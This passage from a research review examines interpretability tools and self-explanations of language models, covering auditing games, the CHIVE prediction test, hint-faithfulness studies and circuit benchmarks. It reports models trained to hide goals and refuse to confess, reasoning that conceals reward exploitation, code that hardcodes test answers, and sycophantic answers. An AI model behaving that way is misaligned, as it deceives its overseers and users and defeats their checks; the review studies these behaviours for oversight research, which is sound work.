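These results count against sparse autoencoders, but not against looking inside models, because the linear probe also uses activations. They also provide little evidence about explanation, because the probe's task was to recognise harmful requests, whether or not the model went on to comply. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation.

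### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game with a model they had trained to exploit the way its answers were rewarded and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but the study also introduced techniques that only involve prompting the model, so the teams' success does not show how much the tools for looking inside the model contributed. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

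Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour either with conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by using only examples of good concealment or by also penalising confessions, and the second method worked better. This produced 56 models.

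The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, without examining the target model's internals. The most successful of these gave the target model pieces of text to continue and raised the rate to 58.0%.

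Tools that read or altered activations helped on only one of the four types of model. Average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions. It hardly changed on models trained on conversations with the weaker method, and it fell by nearly four points on both types trained with the stronger method.

The two best internal tools were activation oracles and steering. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about activations it receives as input. Steering added a pattern to the model's activations, derived from prompts that tend to produce confessions. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though they helped in some cases. For example, one group of models was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16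 when it also had an autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

The agent sometimes had good evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A test of uplift therefore measures both the tool and its user.

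### Turning activations into sentences

A newer tool tries to make activations easier to use by describing them in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of text, and the other, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

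$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\big]$$

so the text has to preserve as much of the activation as possible. The text could in principle become a private code that only $R$ understands. But paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to agents investigating the model from Marks's auditing game. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the data that had caused it. The tool had also helped Anthropic while it was developing Claude Opus 4.6, when an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian,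 even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the prompt, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than particular claims. They also have some causal evidence that the themes matter. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of one activation, used $R$ to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

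### Finding odd behaviour and editing the prompt

Hidden behaviours in auditing games are artificial. To study behaviours that nobody had planted, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
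2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out surprising behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes/no question that another model will use to decide whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. For each edit, it collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
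4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function for choosing random numbers. If $r$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, the function computes

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by saying that it was 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

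Other edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the program did not help, and even a comment explaining what the two inputs did reduced the rate only to 73%. The investigator concluded that the names caused the mistake. This explanation is well tested, but it does not describe how the names cause the mistake inside the network.

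Karvonen and colleagues use the results of the edits to create claims, rather than assuming that the investigator's explanations are correct. Each claim states that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. For example, the claim that renaming the inputs matters counts as true because the rate fell by 83 points. The false claims are fairly hard to spot, since each concerns an edit that the investigator thought worth trying. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about the smaller model Qwen3-8B.

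### Three tools without uplift

Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. The model always saw the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. They repeated the test on Gemma with two other predictors. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rate a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

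| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for a version of it that wrote out its reasoning. Allowing more uses of each tool made no difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for the tools.

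The predictors made some use of the tools. Gemma had once misread the code \*&a5 as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising a program. At first, Opus thought the surrounding code had probably misled Gemma. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compilers and never the surrounding code, so Opus correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw \*&a5 alone.

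In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using the name when the investigator changed that default. The autoencoder's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, Opus wrongly answered that the default did not matter. It had slightly favoured the right answer when it saw only the conversation.

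Descriptions that stated the cause of a behaviour would have been much more useful. Karvonen and colleagues found such statements in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. They contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding those hints to the predictions that Opus made from the conversation alone raised its score by only 0.001.

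The autoencoder also made Opus more likely to predict that edits would have no effect, perhaps because Opus treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was none. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from auditing games to where the evidence is. Training a model to have a narrow hidden behaviour often leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. The Twitch case had no such anomaly because the cause was in the prompt. Any reader could see it there but did not know that this part of the prompt mattered.

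This is plausible, but it exaggerates the contrast. Karvonen and colleagues cite Sheshadri's results as clear uplift, but in those results the internal tools helped on only one of four types of model, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any of them. And one of the two best internal tools worked by steering the model, which CHIVE's predictors were not allowed to do.

The two kinds of study also set different tasks. An auditor has to think of the hidden behaviour and can follow up a clue by questioning the model. The agent that noticed features for regulation still had to ask about AI policy before it found the bias. CHIVE's predictors already know the behaviour and the proposed edit, and have to judge whether the edit matters without trying it. A tool could be good at suggesting ideas but poor at testing them. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of planting the behaviour,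 researchers could give predictors claims about edits to a model with planted behaviours, or ask auditors to find natural ones.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that current tools suggest many new ideas, at least for explaining a particular known behaviour. They took four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had pointed to a cause, including the replies in Russian, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. Both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included hints, but the result suggests that a good guesser would often have had the idea without the autoencoders.

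### Training models to predict themselves

A model might use information about its internals that none of these tools can express. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used the same kind of claims to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether an edit would have changed what it did. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had carried out the investigations of its own behaviour, so it could not simply have been learning from a more capable model.

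Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. The improvement also carried over to a different kind of test, in which a user's opinion or a planted hint might have influenced the model's answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model still reported influence too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered.

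These gains apparently did not come from self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. A model using private information about its own internals should have predicted itself better than the other model did. An earlier study of the same two models did find such an advantage on the narrower task of recognising the influence of planted hints, so the question remains open.

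Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, with worse results. The larger model's accuracy at reporting when a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. When other models used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors did better but strong ones were misled, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

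### What the null result counts against

CHIVE's results do not show that the tools' descriptions are false. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that someone can test by editing the prompt, and they explicitly exclude accounts of the model's internal computation. A description can be true and still not help anyone predict what the model will do, as with the printout of GPT-J's multiplications.

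The results do count against these three tools as aids to prediction. All three describe what a model's activations contain, and they might do better if they also described how one activation affects another. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator that Opus 4.6 was using for an arithmetic problem, so that it returned 492. The model still reported the correct answer, 491. A graph of influences between features, like the one for Haiku's addition, showed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and that this had outweighed the calculator's result. That explanation implies that the model is more likely to repeat the calculator's mistake on problems too hard for it to solve in advance. CHIVE did not test tools that produce such graphs.

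The test may also be unfavourable to internal tools. Opus 4.6 wrote the edits after reading the prompts and responses, so a careful reader could suspect most of the causes it found. The researchers then kept only behaviours with a clear cause that a prompt edit could change. A predictor that can read the whole conversation has a large advantage on such cases. Activations might reveal more about causes that never appear in the text, such as an internal representation that the conversation may be a test. It is also unclear how much the tools could have improved the predictions, since nobody knows how many of these effects can be predicted without trying the edit.

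Karvonen and colleagues reply that people most need internal tools when nothing else can check the answer, so researchers should first show that a tool works on questions with known answers. Failure on those questions is a bad sign for harder cases. This is a good reason to be cautious about the tools' results, but it is weaker if the harder cases are of a different kind, because a tool can fail at one kind of question and still work on another.

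Predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, because doing so could amount to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. That restriction is reasonable, but it excludes the evidence on which mechanists and interventionists rely most. Researchers could instead let a predictor intervene freely on other prompts, then ask it for a prediction about a new one. If it had found a real mechanism, such as a tendency to rely on the names of inputs more than on the arithmetic, what it had learned should also apply to the new prompt.

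In CHIVE, descriptions of a model's activations gave no predictive advantage over reading the conversation. This null result does not contradict mechanists who claim only that a true explanation must match the mechanism. It is harder to reconcile with the expectation that present tools can use access to a model's internals to improve predictions. Gao, for example, hopes that understanding networks will help people foresee when safety methods will fail. Defenders of that hope can blame the tools, but they then need to produce better ones that improve predictions on a test like this.

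## Does a predictive explanation name the real cause?

Although the tools in the CHIVE test did not improve predictions, other explanations do, but they may still be wrong about why the model behaved as it did. Self-explanations are a good test case because most of the evidence on how well explanations predict behaviour concerns them, and researchers have also tested whether they mention a cause that the researchers put in the prompt.

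### Hints planted in the prompt

Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question about chemistry. A researcher asks the question again with an extra line, "A professor of chemistry thinks the answer is C". The model now answers C and gives an explanation that mentions only acids. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so unless the model's answers vary at random, the professor's opinion caused the change, and the explanation omits it.

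Researchers repeat this over many questions, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the explanation acknowledges the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized the design in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added to the prompts features such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. These shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

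Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training taught a model to exploit the hints for reward, its reasoning disclosed this in less than 2% of cases.

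Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, so the low rates for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 do not hold for all reasoning models. The rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

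Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. This interpretation may be too strong, because a model can mention a professor without recognising that the professor changed its answer. Final answers are also usually much shorter than the reasoning.

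OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information.

The test is valuable because the researcher knows one real cause, but an explanation that mentions the professor may still be wrong about everything else. Random variation is another problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. If some answers would have switched to C even without the hint, the hint did not influence them, so their explanations can omit it without leaving out a cause. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question many times with and without the hint.

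The test also stops working when models stop following hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). A model that ignores the professor's hint provides no cases to count, but its explanations of ordinary answers may be no more accurate than before.

An explanation that fails the hint test can still predict well. Suppose more chemistry questions each come with the opinion of a professor who is always right. An observer who believes the explanation about acids will expect the model to choose the chemically correct option each time. The model will do so, but because the professor recommended that option. The claim that a risk model uses postcodes has the same fault, since it predicts well as long as postcodes and arrests are correlated.

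### How well self-explanations predict

Without a planted hint, researchers usually test self-explanations by their counterfactual simulatability.

How well an explanation predicts a model's outputs on new inputs varies a lot between tasks. Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news stories, answer patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, and explain each output. Human annotators then checked whether the elements of each explanation reappeared in the model's outputs on new inputs. For the summaries, 81% to 89% of the elements reappeared, compared with only 51% to 59% for the medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the measure is better suited to tasks that require a skill than to tasks that require knowledge. A model can summarise most stories in much the same way, but its medical advice depends on the details of each case.

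The high figure for summaries is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison condition without explanations. For example, anyone would expect a summary to include the key event, even without reading an explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did make this comparison. They edited yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, by replacing a key term with a related one, changing "all" to "some", adding a relevant fact, or reversing an assumption. They also used follow-up questions written by language models. Two other models, one weaker and one stronger, tried to predict the answers with and without the explanations.

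Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of the gain may have come from the predictors guessing more often. They could apparently decline to answer, and on one set of questions the weaker one scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

People gained much less than the model predictor did. When 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. One volunteer had predicted correctly, then read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed to a wrong prediction. The model predictor agreed with the volunteers only about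 60% of the time, so gains for models are a poor guide to gains for people.

How much an explanation improves predictions also depends on its form. Hong and Roth's later study tested three small models that answered questions about encyclopedia passages. Reasoning written before the answer improved another model's predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterward improved them by only 3 to 4 points. The researchers also altered parts of each passage to find which ones influenced the answer. Naming the most influential sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

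Mayne and colleagues tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of their questions came from real records, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to resign. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer a question about another record that differed in at most two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs.

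Explanations helped for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on average. To allow for differences in how much room there was to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of wrong predictions that explanations correct. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they correct 9 of every 30 wrong predictions, so NSG is 30%. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models. It was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

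In one of those dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

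Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues therefore calculated how well a predictor could do if it knew each model's most likely answer to every question. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. Randomness accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

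### Training models to write more predictive explanations

If good predictions showed that an explanation named the real cause, training a model to write more predictive explanations should make it better at reporting causes in general. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models this way by rewarding written reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In some experiments, they removed a planted hint from the question. In others, a model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".

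The training raised the score by about 35 points with planted hints, but by only about 2 points with ordinary related questions. Karvonen and colleagues take this as evidence that strong results with hints may overstate how well such methods work in general.

The two figures measure different things, however. The 2 points are a change in the accuracy of predictions, which was already fairly high before training. For the hints, Hase and Potts used a score that combines the detection rate $r$ (the share of hint-driven answers that an observer of the reasoning identifies as such) with the share $s$ of unaffected answers that the observer correctly identifies as unaffected:

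$$G = \sqrt{r \times s}$$

A model that always named the hint as the cause of its answer would have $r = 1$ and $s = 0$, so it would score zero. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the detection rate from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model had therefore learned to mention hints mainly when they affected its answer.

Training still had a narrow effect. Hase and Potts trained models separately on hints and on ordinary questions, and saw no transfer between the two. Even among hints, training on those that favour an answer did not prepare a model for every other kind. Training a large Qwen model this way raised its score from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one, such as a fake comment marking the answer as incorrect.

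On ordinary questions, some of the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better explanations. Hase and Potts also had the predictor work from the model's first answer without its reasoning, and these predictions improved after training too on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the reasoning became more useful, but the accuracy it added rose only from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other.

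It is also somewhat unclear what the training achieved with hints. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it was not. Before training, the model called it a minor matter and agreed with her. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and gave the same answer as before training. The new reasoning correctly implies that her opinion decided the answer. But the model never argued for the opposite answer before training, so the training may have changed how it reaches its answer as well as making its description of that process more honest.

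### What else can raise a prediction score

A predictor may do well because it can already do the task, so researchers measure uplift instead of accuracy alone. Hase and Potts go further by keeping only the ordinary questions on which the predictor's own answer differs from the model's, so a predictor that simply gives its own answer will be wrong.

But uplift can also come from facts about the task that the explanation contains. Hong and Roth found this when they swapped reasoning between models in their study of encyclopedia passages. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes.

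This control can remove too much. If two models both rely on a patient's age, an explanation that mentions age is true of both, but the swap will make it look like general information about the task. The small advantage that remains, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, measures how much of the predictive value is specific to the model, not how much of the explanation is true.

An explanation can also help by repeating part of the input. The predictors in Hong and Roth's study had the whole passage, but a sentence quoted from it may have drawn their attention to the facts they needed for the next question. When a model instead rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. This suggests that the quoted text helped more than the claim that the model had relied on it. One control is to present randomly chosen parts of the passage in the same way, and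 Hong and Roth use a baseline of this kind. If random sentences help as much as influential ones, the gain does not depend on correctly identifying which sentences influenced the model.

Explanations may also repeat the model's answer, and a predictor that sees the answer can guess that the model will stick to it. So that this doesn't count as a benefit of the explanation, researchers should show the predictor the answer both with and without the explanation, as every study described here that has a baseline does.

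Easy questions are another problem. In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers without an explanation when the only change was to a word such as "all" or "some". We learn little about an explanation from a high score on these questions. Mayne and colleagues therefore mixed records with different correct answers, so that a model doing the task well would have to change its answer on some of them. CHIVE's plausible false claims serve a similar purpose.

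Questions can also differ too much from the original. A prediction may then fail even if the explanation is sound, because the predictor does not know what the model believes about something else, as in the example of pigs and chopsticks. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the two records differ in at most two features.

An explanation may still improve predictions after all these controls. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of self-explanations over substitutes as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict themselves and each other. Even if the advantage is real, it could have another explanation, similar to the barometer case.

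Suppose training has given a model a strong association between chest pain and heart disease. The model then tends to mention chest pain when it explains a diagnosis, and to give weight to chest pain when it diagnoses the next patient. Its explanation would help to predict its next answer even if it had diagnosed the first patient on the basis of age, because the association would produce both the explanation and the next answer. A model from another family would have slightly different associations, so its explanations would predict the first model's answers slightly less well.

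Changing only the chest pain in the first patient's record would test the explanation directly. Some of Mayne and colleagues' pairs differ in the feature an explanation cites, but the average score combines them with many pairs that do not.

### Prediction without truth, and truth without prediction

Explanations of models show the pattern that psychologists call a double dissociation. In psychology, the term describes cases where one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

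| Explanation | Does it help a reader predict? | Does it describe the process correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| "I carried the one", for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition | Yes, if the reader could not otherwise work out the sum | No, if the tracing is right |
| "The model uses postcodes", for a risk model that uses only arrests | Yes, on unedited files | No |
| The word that most influenced an answer about a passage | No, the change was between −1.1 and +0.6 points | Yes, if the measurement of influence is right |
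| A printout of every multiplication in GPT-J | No, if the reader is a person | Yes |

Unlike the third column, the second depends on the reader. Haiku's explanation may teach someone who cannot add to predict most of its answers, but it is no use to someone who can. The same explanations of yes/no answers helped the weaker of two predictors twice as much as the stronger one, though the models had produced their answers in the same way in both cases.

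The example of the most influential word is less clear-cut than the printout, because a single word is a very incomplete account of how a model answers a question. A longer account that included the word might help readers a great deal. But the example does show that someone can correctly measure and report a real influence without helping readers predict the model. A low prediction score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false.

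### How much a successful prediction proves

A successful prediction supports an explanation to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the explanation were false. Let $T$ mean that the explanation names the real cause, $F$ that it does not, and $S$ that a prediction based on it succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(F \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid F)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

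Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model that answered C and wrote about acids really chose C because of the acids. She first asks it another chemistry question that also comes with a correct opinion from the professor. Say a correct answer, which the explanation predicts, has a 90% chance if the explanation is true and an 85% chance if the model was following the professor. If the model answers correctly, the odds become 0.90 to 0.85, so her confidence rises only from 50% to about 51%.

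Now she deletes the professor's opinion from the original question. If the acids were the reason, the model should still answer C with a probability of, say, 95%. If it was following the professor, the probability might be 20%. A second C would raise her confidence that the acids were the reason from 50% to about 83%, and a different answer would lower it to about 6%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why an average over many related questions can be poor evidence of faithfulness. Most of the questions may be like the first one, where true and false explanations lead to the same prediction. A test that changes the supposed cause and keeps other likely causes fixed provides much more evidence. A planted hint makes such a test easy because the researcher knows what to remove. Without one, someone first has to think of the other likely causes.

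A failed prediction is often stronger evidence than a successful one. If GPT-5.2 follows a principle of not taking active measures, it should drive straight on regardless of who is in the road. Its answer changed after a single swap of who was in the road, which made that explanation doubtful. A careful tester would still run both versions several times, since the model might have changed its answer at random.

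Good average scores also do not show that a particular explanation is reliable. A judge may know that a model's explanations correct a third of wrong predictions, but not whether the explanation in front of her is one that would mislead every predictor. She could ask for the score to be recalculated with the cited factor changed in this defendant's file.

That would show whether the score depends on the factor, but not which steps lead from the factor to the score. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can test some of the steps by editing them. Young describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied considerably between tasks, so evidence that a model uses its stated steps on one task may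 not apply to another.

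## Tests where the mechanism is known, and proofs

A hint planted in a prompt gives researchers one cause they can be sure of. In some systems, engineers designed every part and know exactly how the system produces each output. Researchers can test an explanation method on such a system by comparing the method's findings with the design. When the mechanism is unknown, they can sometimes run an equally firm check by using an explanation to prove that a network gives the right answers.

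### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502 chip the way neuroscientists analyse brains. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of the chip.

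Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Its adder carries the one, using smaller circuits that each add two binary digits and pass any carry to the next circuit.

The researchers removed each transistor in turn, much as an injury removes part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

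Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another method infers that one region influences another if its past activity helps to predict the other's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors correctly picked out the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal, but knowing about these doesn't explain how the chip computes anything.

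None of this came close to the textbook account. Jonas and Kording concede that each game uses many functions at once, and think that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also did not try interchange interventions, such as recording the voltage of a wire that might hold the carry during one addition and setting the wire to that voltage during another. They say the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. Their study is therefore strong evidence against expecting enough data to reveal a mechanism, but weaker evidence against testing a specific hypothesis by intervention.

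### Networks built to run a chosen algorithm

AI researchers can build their own test cases. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so a researcher knows in advance which part performs which step. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 such programs and the transformers compiled from them. They had hoped that language models would write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 57 of 101 right, and people had to write the rest.

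Compiled networks do not look much like trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) aims to narrow the gap with 85 networks trained to respond to interchange interventions as compiled networks do. These networks also contain attention heads that play no part in the algorithm, which a good method should leave out of the circuit. One more network follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for supplying "Mary".

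In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods mostly on ordinary trained models, whose correct circuits are unknown. They also trained one network to output "Mary" through a known circuit.

In the first half of the benchmark, each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers keep the top-ranked ones as a circuit $C$, replace everything else with activations from a different prompt, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

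$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the other prompt, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced. If $m$ is 3 for the whole model, −3 with everything replaced and 1.5 for the circuit, then $f$ is 4.5/6, or 75%. Mueller and colleagues test circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit $C_k$, and average the distance from 100%:

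$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

On the network with the known circuit, researchers can score a method directly by calculating the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD for GPT-2 small on the same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
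| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Quick estimate of the effect of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Quick estimate, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| More careful estimate, made in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Matching what one part writes to what another reads, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |

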